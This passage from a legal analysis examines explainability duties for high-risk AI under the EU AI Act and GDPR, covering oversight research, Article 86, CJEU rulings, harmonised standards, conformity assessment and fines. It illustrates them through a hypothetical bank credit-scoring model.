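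In the workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), the organisers similarly warned participants that organisations only use AI systems that are very good at their task, which makes the remaining errors very hard to detect, and that people have not been able to raise the systems' accuracy. This claim is stronger than the arithmetic supports. It also treats accuracy as the only goal, whereas Article 14 is about preventing harm. If a wrongful refusal harms an applicant more than a bad loan harms the bank, an officer who prevents 30 wrongful refusals but causes 38 bad loans may still be worth having.

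Explanations may not help reviewers tell good outputs from bad ones. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested an AI about as accurate as the participants, who judged whether beer and book reviews were positive and answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI's advice helped, but adding explanations brought no further gain and made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. Earlier experiments had seemed to show that explanations help, because people with an explained AI did better than people alone. But the AI in those experiments was usually better than the people, so they could improve simply by agreeing with it.

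Both parts of that result can be true at once. Suppose explanations make the credit officer in the first example more trusting, so that the officer catches 40 errors instead of 60 but overturns only 18 correct outputs instead of 36. Missed errors and wrongly overturned outputs would then total 78, almost the same as the 76 before. A bank that measured only accuracy would conclude that explanations were harmless, even though the officer missed 20 more of the system's errors.

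Explanations can also help people reject an AI's wrong answers. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) describes five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check, people followed fewer wrong answers. When checking the explanation took as much effort as solving the maze, the benefit shrank or disappeared.

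This difference probably matters more for credit and hiring than any average. A person can check a route drawn through a maze by following it with a finger. A credit officer can't check a SHAP chart that shows "missed payments: −31" this way, because the officer can't recalculate the model. But the officer can check the underlying record. If the screen shows that the file contains a missed payment from March, the officer can ask the applicant about it and discover that it belonged to someone with the same name. This catches errors in the data, but it won't reveal that the model gives missed payments too much weight.

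The wider research on human oversight is discouraging. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to make a decision, and explanations from the AI made no significant difference. The combination still often beat people working without AI, and an average over such varied tasks can't predict the result at any one bank. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 experiment in which even specialists, in this case dermatologists, became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer.

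The evidence closest to Annex III comes from the Commission's Joint Research Centre. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either an AI programmed to be fair or one that discriminated. The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, so their oversight didn't prevent the discrimination. In interviews afterwards, participants tended to put their company's interests before fairness and wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation.

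That experiment varied the fairness of the advice, not the quality of explanations, so it can't show whether a good explanation would have helped. But it does weaken the idea that experienced staff will notice a biased system by themselves. Any single recommendation may look reasonable, and the bias only appears when someone compares hundreds of decisions. A subgroup test is therefore better suited to detecting it than oversight of individual cases.

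A provider can test whether oversight works for its own system by planting errors. It could give 20 credit officers 50 files each, five of them with wrong scores, and count how many of the 100 planted errors they catch. Another 20 officers could assess the same files without seeing any score. If the first group misses many problems that the second group finds, the score is making officers less careful. Repeating the test with and without the displayed main reason would show whether the explanation helps.

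The provider should include the test result in its calculation of residual risk. If it assumed that officers would catch 80 of 100 wrong scores, but they caught only 25 in the test, 75 would get through, almost four times the 20 it expected. If that exceeds the provider's own limit, a stronger warning in the instructions is unlikely to reduce the number enough. Under Article 9(5), the provider then has to return to the first step and change the model or narrow what the bank may use it for.

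## Explanations owed to people affected by a decision

Even a bank with a well-tested model and careful credit officers will refuse some people who would have repaid. Often only the applicant knows the facts that show the refusal was wrong, such as that the missed payment on her file belongs to someone else, or that she started a better job last month. To use those facts, she has to know what the bank relied on. Article 86 of the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can both entitle her to an explanation.

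### What Article 86 requires

The right to an explanation in Article 86 belongs to any affected person "subject to a decision". A mortgage applicant can use it, but a partner who would have shared the house without signing the application probably can't. The deployer must have based the decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The European Commission's consolidated text excludes point 2 of that annex, which covers critical infrastructure, so residents have no right to an explanation under this article if an AI safety system for the power grid cuts off their district.

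A bank can't avoid Article 86 by having an officer sign every refusal, because the article doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. Recital 171 uses a narrower phrase, "based mainly upon" the output. A bank could cite the recital if the system's score was one of many considerations, though a court would give more weight to the article.

The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, "in a way that they consider" harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The applicant's own view of the harm therefore counts, and she doesn't have to prove discrimination before asking for the information that might reveal it. A court would probably still decide whether the effect is significant. A refused mortgage would surely qualify, but a slightly lower overdraft limit might not.

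If these conditions are met, the deployer owes her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The bank designed the procedure, so it should be able to explain the system's role even if nobody can explain the model. It knows when the score came in, whether a low score led to an automatic refusal, and what else the officer considered.

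"Main elements" is harder to interpret. A letter saying that she scored 452 and needed 480 identifies the element that settled the case, but doesn't tell her which of her circumstances mattered. That is hardly meaningful, especially since under recital 171 the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. But Article 86 is about the decision, and it doesn't mention the model's inner workings or a main reason. The bank probably has to connect the score to her data in some way she can use, but doesn't have to rank all 20 features.

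The article has no exception for a deployer whose provider can't explain the output. Paragraph 2 recognises only exceptions and restrictions that follow from EU or national law. A bank that buys the 800-tree model is therefore responsible for an explainability gap it didn't create. The bank can best reduce that risk before it buys, for example by insisting on a function that lets staff re-run the model with changed data.

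*The Right to Explanation (2025)* criticises Article 86 for structural weaknesses in enforceability and accountability. The Article's wording partly supports this criticism, since it sets no deadline for the explanation and includes no right to have the decision reviewed.

### When a score is already a decision

Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the same right (Article 86(3)). The main provision that might do so is Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions covered by Article 22, which are those that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects.

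The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) widened that category in *SCHUFA*. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it was calculated, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said that its customers made the decisions. The CJEU (2023) held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the result. According to the German court, an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. That court had also warned that if scoring didn't count as a decision, there would be a gap in protection, because the agency would owe no explanation and the lender would lack the information to give one.

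The judgment concerned an agency and a separate lender, but similar reasoning could apply within one bank. The Court gave no percentage for when a score plays what it called a "determining role". If officers confirm 1,980 of 2,000 refusals that the model recommends, Article 22 probably still covers those decisions despite the officers' signatures, but the score is much less likely to play a determining role if they overturn 600.

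| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated ones, including a score on which a lender draws strongly | Those based on a high-risk system's output, even if a person decides |
| Who must explain | The controller (the firm that determines how and why it uses the data), which can be a credit agency | The deployer |
| What they must explain | The logic involved | The system's role and the decision's main elements |
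| Right to contest | In Article 22(3), for decisions that rely on a contract or consent | None in the article itself |

*Déjà vu? (2025)* concludes that Article 86 complements the GDPR despite their similarities, and the difference in the first row supports this conclusion. Article 86 matters most when an officer really makes the decision but gives the score some weight.

The *SCHUFA* reasoning doesn't transfer easily to Article 86, which separates a system's output from the decision a deployer takes based on it, so a score can hardly be both. This causes a problem when a lender buys scores from an agency that counts as the deployer. If the lender draws strongly on the score, the applicant can still seek an explanation from the agency under the GDPR. If the lender relies on it only partly, she may find that neither firm clearly owes her an explanation under Article 86 or the GDPR.

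For consumer loans, a third law may help. Article 18 of the EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 gives consumers a right to an explanation from the lender, and to a review, when a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing, even if that processing isn't the sole basis. Member states had to apply the directive from 20 November 2026, so under Article 86(3) the AI Act could add little for many of these loans. A bank would do best to write one letter that meets the requirements of all three laws.

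### The judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

The most detailed guidance on such an explanation comes from the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found her credit standing insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested very good credit standing.

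In 2019 an Austrian court found that the company hadn't explained itself sufficiently, but the City of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling. When she challenged this, the next court appointed an expert, who thought she should receive at least:

- the personal data used
- the mathematical formula
- the value she received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data would have received the same value

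The expert also wanted the company to list scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its explanation.

The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

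The word "actually" matters for post-hoc explanations. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation (2026)*, citing work from 2017, argues that data protection law offers weak guarantees because it doesn't require explanations to be faithful to the model. That criticism is harder to sustain after this judgment. The Court also required Dun & Bradstreet to explain how it had reached the result behind the refusal, if that result differed from the one it sent her. By the same logic, a bank can't train a short decision tree to imitate its credit model and then present the tree's reasons as the model's, unless it knows the two agree in the applicant's case.

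The Court suggested that, for profiling, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the woman how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This closely resembles a counterfactual explanation, but the national court must decide whether it is sufficient, and a single counterfactual won't necessarily be. An applicant who learns that changing one item out of 20 would have changed the decision still doesn't know whether the other 19 mattered.

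Trade secrets don't justify a blanket refusal. If a firm believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it has to give the protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret. A lender that buys its model should therefore make sure the provider will hand the information to an authority, since the lender may not have it.

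### Can complexity excuse a missing explanation?

The CJEU held that the complexity of the operations can't relieve a firm of its duty to explain. But the dispute was mainly about information that Dun & Bradstreet wouldn't disclose, so the Court didn't have to decide what happens when nobody has the information. A bank with an opaque network could argue that it can't be legally required to do something impossible.

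That argument has two weaknesses: the bank chose the network, and it can still let a person decide. Article 22 allows solely automated decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. For those based on a contract or consent, the bank must provide safeguards, including human intervention and a way to contest the decision. According to the Court, those rights don't fully serve their purpose if people have to use them without understanding the reasons for the decision. A bank that can't explain an automated refusal therefore can't fully provide those safeguards, which it needs in order to automate the refusal.

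The Court cited guidelines under which firms should find simple ways to convey the rationale or criteria behind a decision, without necessarily giving a complex account of the algorithm. The technical documentation for the 800-tree model left open which feature lowered a refused applicant's score the most. The bank can still describe which data it used, what the model predicts, how the score affected the decision, and how different data would have changed the result. Being unable to explain part of the model therefore doesn't always prevent a bank from lawfully explaining its decision.

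Complexity is unlikely to be an excuse under Article 86 either. Its wording is similar to the GDPR's, and *The Right to an Explanation in Practice* (Metikoš and Ausloos, 2025) argues that GDPR case law can help answer the questions Article 86 leaves open. But a court could require less under Article 86, because it refers to the main elements of the decision, while the GDPR refers to the logic involved.

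### Planned changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the GDPR through a second Digital Omnibus, separate from the one that amended the AI Act. The proposed Article 22 would have listed the cases in which a decision "may be" based solely on automated processing. A May 2026 draft from the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states, restored the right not to be subject to such decisions. The draft kept the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision, and it didn't amend Article 15(1)(h).

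One change would still make it easier for a lender to justify automating a refusal, though the lender would owe the explanation either way. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note on an earlier draft, explains that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if it could also be taken by other means.

The drafts also differ on when a firm may refuse a request for access. The Commission's draft would have allowed a refusal if someone abused the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A bank might have tried to use this rule to refuse an applicant who wanted evidence for a dispute about her loan. The May draft instead requires the firm to show that the person intended to abuse the right.

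None of this is law yet. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, but negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament has one too (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Members of Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). A joint committee draft from June largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions that an earlier committee draft had proposed (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026).

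### Understanding a refusal and contesting it

An applicant can understand why they were refused and still have no means of challenging the decision. *Beyond Explanation (2026)* gives the example of a woman whom a lender refuses for "insufficient credit history and high debt-to-income ratio". To dispute these reasons, she would also need to know, for instance, which debts the lender counted and what income it assumed. The paper argues that people need access to evidence before a dispute reaches court.

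*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability (2026)* notes that some scholars derive the right to an explanation from the right to contest a decision. The CJEU reasoned similarly in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, saying that a main purpose of the information is to enable people to contest the decision. BEUC wants explanations under Article 86 to meet the same standard. If explanations are meant to help people contest decisions, one that is true and easy to read can still be inadequate.

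Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish contesting a decision from recourse, which concerns what an applicant could change to get a better result next time. To contest a refusal, she has to show that it was wrong given her circumstances as they are now. They find that counterfactuals, LIME and anchors are of limited value for this. A counterfactual such as "with no missed payments, you would have got the loan" takes the model's standards as given, so it shows her how to meet them but not whether her missed payments should have counted against her.

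SHAP has a related weakness. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* argues that someone who challenges a SHAP explanation is only challenging an approximation of the model. The paper goes too far in claiming that such explanations have no formal relationship to the process that produced the output, since SHAP calculates its values by running the model. Even so, if she proves that her change of address can't have been the main reason, the bank can admit that the explanation was wrong and still refuse the loan.

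This doesn't make explanations useless for contesting a decision. The same counterfactual about missed payments becomes valuable if one of the payments isn't hers, because it shows that the error may have cost her the loan. She also has several grounds that don't depend on explaining the model:

- **The data is wrong.** The GDPR entitles her to a copy of her personal data and to have mistakes corrected.
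- **The bank misused the score.** The provider may have excluded people in her situation from the system's intended purpose.
- **The model lacked a relevant fact.** A new employment contract may matter more than anything in her old account data.

Discrimination is much harder for her to prove alone, because she can't see how the bank decided other applications. She would need help from an authority, a consumer organisation or a court that can find out.

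### A refused applicant with no settled main reason

Suppose the woman asks for a loan of €10,000 and the 800-tree model gives her a score of 452, below the bank's minimum of 480. The main reason is missed payments in three of five SHAP runs and a recent change of address in the other two. The bank therefore has no sound basis for telling her that either is the main reason.

It can, however, change her data one item at a time and run the model again. The results might be:

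| Change to her data | Score | Reaches 480? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 452 | No |
| One missed payment instead of two | 471 | No |
| No missed payments | 486 | Yes |
| €300 more monthly income | 463 | No |
| A loan of €8,000 instead of €10,000 | 483 | Yes |
| Three years at her address instead of six months | 449 | No |

Each score comes directly from the model and is calculated without a comparison sample, so the instability of SHAP doesn't affect it. The last row also shows the danger of choosing one of the SHAP results. If the bank had blamed her recent move, she might have waited two and a half years and then scored three points lower.

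As with any counterfactual, these results may not hold if the model or the applicant's other circumstances change. The bank could also leave out rows that reflect badly on it, so it should decide in advance which items to vary for every applicant, and by how much. Those items should include characteristics such as age if the model uses them, because leaving them out could hide discrimination.

The bank can still truthfully tell her:

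- An AI system scored her application at 452, and the bank refuses applications below 480 unless an officer decides otherwise.
- The score estimates the risk that she won't repay. About one in ten past borrowers with similar scores didn't.
- The system used the 20 items in the attached list, with the values and sources shown, and she can ask the bank to correct them.
- With no missed payments, or with a loan of €8,000, she would have reached 480 if everything else had stayed the same. The other changes that the bank tested wouldn't have been enough.
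- The bank can't name one main reason for the score, because repeated calculations gave different answers.
- She can ask an officer to review the refusal, and can send evidence that the system didn't have.

(The one-in-ten figure is invented, and a real bank would need its own data to support such a claim.) A letter like this would probably satisfy both Article 86 and the GDPR as the CJEU interprets it. It covers the procedure, the data and the effect of different data, and it gives her specific facts to check. The admission about the main reason may make the bank look bad, but without it she could assume that missed payments fully explained the decision.

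The letter has to change if the bank uses the safeguard in the instructions for use, under which an officer reviews such cases in full without relying on the score. If the officer refuses the loan because repayments would take half of the applicant's income after rent, the letter has to give that reason instead of the table of scores, which wouldn't explain the officer's decision. Article 86 might not apply to this refusal, since the officer didn't base it on the system's output. The bank should still mention that the system sent the case for review, and it must be able to show that the officer didn't rely on the score.

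### Where the bank has to stop relying on the score

The letter works because the model uses 20 items that the applicant can recognise. The network that condenses account transactions is harder to explain, but the bank can still test it by removing a month of overdrafts and running it again. If such tests reveal a pattern, for example that overdrafts in the past six months account for most of the difference, the bank can tell her that. If no change that she could recognise has a consistent effect, she can't work out what to dispute, so the bank shouldn't base an automated refusal on that part of the score. It could have an officer read the account statements instead.

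A disputed item also suspends the score. If she shows that one of the two missed payments isn't hers, the bank has to correct the data and run the model again. The new score would be 471, which is still too low. She may still contest the decision with other evidence, but neither side should keep arguing about the old score of 452.

Sometimes the re-runs give the bank a reason to doubt the score. If an extra missed payment *raised* her score, the model would be behaving implausibly for applicants similar to her. It could still be right about her, but the bank would have no good way to tell from the score, so an officer should decide on other grounds. The same applies if the provider has reported that scores are unreliable for a group she belongs to, or has ruled out using the system for that group.

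In the last case, she asks for human intervention and sends her new employment contract, which the model can't take into account. The officer needs the authority to approve the loan despite the score and, if they refuse it, a reason that addresses the contract. If the bank's rules allow neither, the bank hasn't given her the human intervention that Article 22(3) requires, however well it has explained the score.

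## How standards, assessors and authorities judge a documented gap

A refused credit applicant can dispute that one decision. Separately, the provider of a credit-scoring system is the first to judge whether it can lawfully sell the system with a known explainability gap. Outside assessors check some other high-risk systems before sale, and public authorities can examine any high-risk system afterwards. Providers, assessors and authorities will all need a way to tell whether an output is interpretable enough, but no European standard provides one yet.

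### What following a standard proves

If a system follows a harmonised standard, authorities must presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers, unless they can show that it doesn't. The European Commission, in its request to the standards bodies, says this presumption of conformity applies to Articles 9 to 15, but only as far as the cited standard covers them. Standards are voluntary, so a provider can prove compliance in another way, but it then has to make the whole case itself.

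If a future standard allowed SHAP's main reason to change in at most 10% of repeat runs, the credit-scoring provider, whose rate is 14%, would not get the presumption of conformity. It wouldn't automatically breach Article 13, because the Act contains no such limit. If the standard allowed 20%, the provider would get the presumption even though at least 280 in 1,000 refusals have no settled main reason.

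An authority can question whether a harmonised standard is itself adequate, because Article 79(6) lists shortcomings in such standards among the possible causes of non-compliance. The European Commission therefore slightly overstated the position in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, when it wrote that manufacturers relying on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant". Under Article 82, an authority can also demand changes to a system that complies with the Act but still endangers people's rights.

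### One cited standard and several drafts

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents EN 18286:2026 as the first standard to support the AI Act. The standard covers a provider's quality management system, the procedures a company follows to design, test and document its products. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, the standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October after the Commission published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The Commission announced the publication on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

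EVS, Estonia's standards body, links EN 18286 especially to Article 17, which requires a quality management system. A provider could follow the standard fully, keep good test records, and still sell a score that no bank can interpret. Certificates under the older international standard ISO/IEC 42001 won't help much either. The Commission found that standard unsuitable for Article 17, partly because it uses "risk" in a different sense from the Act.

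The standards closest to explainability are still drafts. What began as one planned standard on trustworthiness now has separate parts for logging, transparency and human oversight:

| Document | Subject | Status | Relevance to an unexplained output |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management | Cited in the Official Journal | Orderly records of the gap |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft, sent out for comment in May 2026 | Records of when a safeguard is triggered |
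| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Draft | Potentially the most relevant |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft, German comment period closed in October 2026 | Has a clause on interpreting outputs |
| EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025 | Vocabulary for transparency | Published in November 2025 | Headings for describing limitations |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Approaches to explainability | International technical specification | Help in choosing methods |

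The contents list of prEN 18229-1 has no heading for outputs that nobody can explain, but it has clauses on events that support monitoring after sale and monitoring by deployers. The provider of the 800-tree model could log every application for which the five SHAP runs disagree, and the bank would see if the share rose from a quarter to a third. The published scope of prEN 18229-2 covers terminology, requirements and guidance on transparency in general and does not mention unexplained outputs.

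iTeh Standards' *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) shows that EN ISO/IEC 12792 classifies the information people may need about a system, with headings for capabilities, functional limitations, precluded uses and access to internal elements. A provider can use these headings in the instructions for use, but doing so gives no presumption of conformity, because EN ISO/IEC 12792 is not a harmonised standard despite its "EN" prefix. Its contents list has no Annex ZA, which in the logging draft maps the standard's clauses to the requirements of the law. ISO/IEC TS 6254, which isn't a European standard, gives no presumption of conformity either.

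### Could a standard settle the question?

The checklist that the Commission uses to review standards requires tests to be reproducible and to demonstrate compliance objectively, which makes standards for explanations hard to write. A clause such as "explanations shall be meaningful to the deployer" would probably fail. A test that limits how often the main reason given by SHAP may change would be easy to reproduce, but it would measure only the explanation's stability, not its faithfulness to the model.

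Under the checklist, drafters should also avoid interpreting legal requirements. A standard therefore isn't supposed to settle the main legal dispute about Article 13(1), which is whether deployers must know the reasons for an output to be able to "interpret" it. In practice, a standard would be hard to write without favoring one reading. If it required only error rates and the meaning of each score, it would adopt the narrower reading, and authorities would have to presume that providers who followed it complied.

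Another criterion is that requirements should concern the product and not a firm's competence or resources. A standard could probably still include a test of whether credit officers understand a display, because a test with typical officers can measure the display, much as a test with typical drivers measures a dashboard.

Time is also short. EN 18286 took about three months from adoption to publication in the Official Journal. At the same pace, the standards bodies would have to adopt a transparency standard by the end of August 2027 for it to help credit-scoring providers on 2 December. A failed vote or a critical review would use up any spare time before that deadline. The Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

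If the standards come too late, Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications", which give the same presumption. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it wasn't planning any at that stage but "could issue guidance" to fill the gaps. It does not appear to have issued guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 yet. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists guidelines on prohibited practices and on the definition of an AI system. The same page gives as one reason for the Act that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision. The Commission therefore knew about the problem, but the page doesn't specify how much of it a provider may leave unsolved.

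### Who writes the standards

Private organisations are deciding how often a displayed reason may be wrong, which is partly a judgement about what applicants deserve. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that large technology companies dominated the committee and that the public couldn't find out who its experts worked for.

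The Commission answered that, according to an internal questionnaire from March 2025, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Outsiders can't easily check this because the Commission holds no official statistics, the membership list doesn't include employers, and the committee's code of conduct forbids participants from revealing one another's affiliations without consent. Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence, since a company can pay someone to attend every meeting.

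The European Ombudsman decided the case on 25 November 2026. According to her office's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and made several suggestions, which don't oblige those bodies to publish anything. Her office announced the decision two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

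Access to the texts is also a practical problem. The German edition of the human oversight draft costs at least €105.20, according to DIN. The Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that harmonised standards become part of EU law once the Commission has cited them, and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission doesn't think the ruling applies to drafts or minutes. A consumer group can comment on a draft during the public enquiry but may therefore never learn why the committee chose one limit over another.

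### Self-assessment and notified bodies

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider needs a conformity assessment. For credit scoring, recruitment and most other uses in Annex III, Article 43(2) requires internal control under Annex VI, with no outside assessor. The other procedure, under Annex VII, involves a notified body, an independent assessor approved by a member state.

| | Internal control (Annex VI) | Notified body (Annex VII) |
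|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The provider | The notified body |
| Quality management | The provider verifies its own system | The body approves the system and audits it periodically |
| Technical documentation | The provider compares it with the requirements | The body examines it, and can demand further tests or run its own |
| Access to the trained model | The provider has whatever its suppliers allow | On a reasoned request, once other reasonable means have failed |
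| If the system falls short | The provider must not declare conformity | The body refuses a certificate and gives reasons |

Under Annex VI, the provider must also check that its development process and monitoring plan match the documentation. If the documentation describes five SHAP runs but the software performs three, the assessment should fail at this step. After a successful assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity and takes responsibility for the result.

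Annex VI doesn't require the check to be independent. The head of model validation who signed the instability test could also decide, a few weeks before the planned launch, that the instability is acceptable. A sensible provider would give that decision to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch, and record any disagreement.

Providers of biometric systems may use internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications for the requirements. Neither exists for most of those requirements, so for now these providers would need a notified body. For medical devices and other products covered by Section A of Annex I, the product's usual assessment also covers the AI requirements.

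A notified body has more tools than a reader of the documentation, but it can't explain the parts of a system that the provider can't explain. Even with the weights of the neural network that condenses account transactions, it would have the same several hundred numbers as the provider and no method for interpreting them. It can still test whether the system is usable despite this, for instance by repeating the provider's SHAP test with new comparison samples.

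Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. If a provider removed the five-run check because banks complained about the number of full reviews, it should treat the removal as a reason to assess the system again, since the original assessment relied on that safeguard.

### What authorities can demand

Since providers assess credit-scoring systems themselves, a market surveillance authority may be the first outsider to read the technical documentation. For a system that a bank uses in its lending, that authority will normally be the bank's financial supervisor (Article 74(6)). An applicant who suspects a breach can complain to the authority under Article 85, even if she cannot prove it herself.

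Under Article 74(12), the authority can get full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and test data, as far as necessary. Article 74(13) allows access to source code only if the authority makes a reasoned request, the code is necessary to assess conformity, and tests based on the data and documentation have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

Source code is often of limited use in judging an explainability gap. The code that trained the 800 trees wouldn't show which feature lowered one applicant's score. The authority would learn more by running the trained model on altered applications. The Act doesn't say whether "source code" includes a trained model, but the EU's general market surveillance regulation lets authorities demand access to embedded software where they need it to check compliance.

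If the authority finds that a system presents a risk and breaks the Act, Article 79 requires it to order corrective action within 15 working days, or sooner if the authority or another product law sets a shorter deadline. The options are to bring the system into compliance, withdraw it from sale or recall it. Three weeks is barely enough to retrain and retest a credit model, so the provider would more likely switch off the display of main reasons, exclude some applicants from the intended purpose, or suspend the system until it had a replacement. If the provider failed to take adequate action, the authority could restrict or ban the system on its national market.

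Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system doesn't comply must immediately take corrective action and inform deployers, without waiting for the authority to notice. If the number of changes in the quarterly test jumps from 140 to 300, the provider has to work out whether the system still complies, as well as update the entry.

### Fines for the gap and fines for hiding it

The Act treats a system that falls short differently from a false answer to an authority:

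| What the provider does | Provisions | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Sells a system whose output banks can't interpret | Articles 13(1), 16 and 99(4) | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Promises banks reliable reasons that it doesn't have | Articles 13(2), 16 and 99(4) | €15 million or 3% |
| Gives an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request | Article 99(5) | €7.5 million or 1% |

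The maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts, or the lower one for small and medium-sized firms. A software group with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million for the breach and €20 million for the false answer. For a small firm with a turnover of €20 million, the limits are €600,000 and €200,000. When setting the fine, the authority has to consider how serious the case is, how many people were affected and whether the firm cooperated.

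A provider can incur the lower fine for giving an authority a misleading answer, even if its system is lawful. For example, if an authority asks how stable the main reasons are, the provider would mislead it by reporting an accurate test result of 0 changes in 1,000 without mentioning that the test used the same comparison sample every time.

Concealing a serious breach would be unwise for a provider, even if the lower maximum fine for a false answer makes it tempting, because the false answer adds to the breach and counts against the provider when the authority sets the fine. Documenting a breach also carries risk. The Act gives no immunity for it, and authorities consider whether an infringement was intentional or negligent. A provider whose own file says that officers can't interpret the output will find it very hard to plead ignorance if it sold the system anyway.

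### A gap that doesn't hinder the bank

The high-risk requirements don't apply to credit scoring until December 2027, so no authority or court has decided a case under them. Any assessment of the hypothetical credit-scoring file must therefore be based on the Act's text. The result depends on what the bank does with the output, so being unable to identify which feature lowered the applicant's score the most can lead to different results for different versions of the product.

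In one version, the software displays only the score, the estimated risk of default and a warning about groups for which the estimate is poor. It also lets staff change an applicant's data and run the model again. It never shows a main reason for the score, and the provider's sales material doesn't promise one.

An assessor would start with what the score is supposed to mean. If the instructions give a default risk of 10% for scores from 440 to 460, the provider should have checked this against past borrowers. If 104 of 1,000 borrowers in that range defaulted, the result would support the claim, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8.5% to 12.3%. The assessor would then look for the same check by subgroup. If 60 of those borrowers had recently moved to the country and 15 of them defaulted, the average would understate that group's risk, which would be about 25%, and the provider would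 have to state this in the instructions.

If those checks hold up, the officer knows what a score of 452 means and when to distrust it. The gap doesn't prevent the bank from using the output appropriately, so the system would probably comply with Article 13(1). The technical documentation should still record the gap, partly because a later version might display reasons.

A court that adopted the stricter reading of "interpret" could disagree. If officers must know why an applicant got a particular score, this version might not pass unless the re-run function gave them enough information. A cautious provider would therefore test that function on a sample of refusals and document how often it found a change that brought the score up to the bank's minimum.

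### A gap that needs safeguards

The version in the worked file entry displays a main reason. Without the five-run check, it would display an unsettled reason for at least 280 in 1,000 refusals, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to give "correct" information. The check makes this version defensible, so most of the assessment should be about whether the check works.

The provider estimates that about 18 unsettled reasons in 1,000 refusals pass the five-run check. A good assessor would notice that this estimate assumes two evenly matched features in every unstable case. If one feature instead prevailed in nine runs out of ten, the same 140 changes would imply about 780 unstable cases, of which about 460 would pass the check. These reasons are less arbitrary than those in evenly matched cases, but a single repeat could still change them.

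The assessor can find out which assumption is closer to the truth by running a sixth calculation for every reason that the software displays:

| In each unstable case | Reasons displayed per 1,000 refusals | Reasons that a sixth run changes |
|---|---|---|
| Two features each win half the runs | About 740 | About 9 |
| One feature wins nine runs in ten | About 680 | About 46 |

With 46 changes, the provider couldn't keep the figure of 18 in its risk assessment. It would have to define how stable a displayed reason must be, then run more calculations, display fewer reasons, or justify the higher number.

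The assessor also has to examine the full reviews that officers carry out when the five runs disagree. If a trial shows that officers copy the model's recommendation in 99 of 100 such reviews, the provider needs to find out, for example by planting errors, whether the model was nearly always right or the officers weren't really reviewing anything. If the review is a formality, the provider can't count it as a safeguard.

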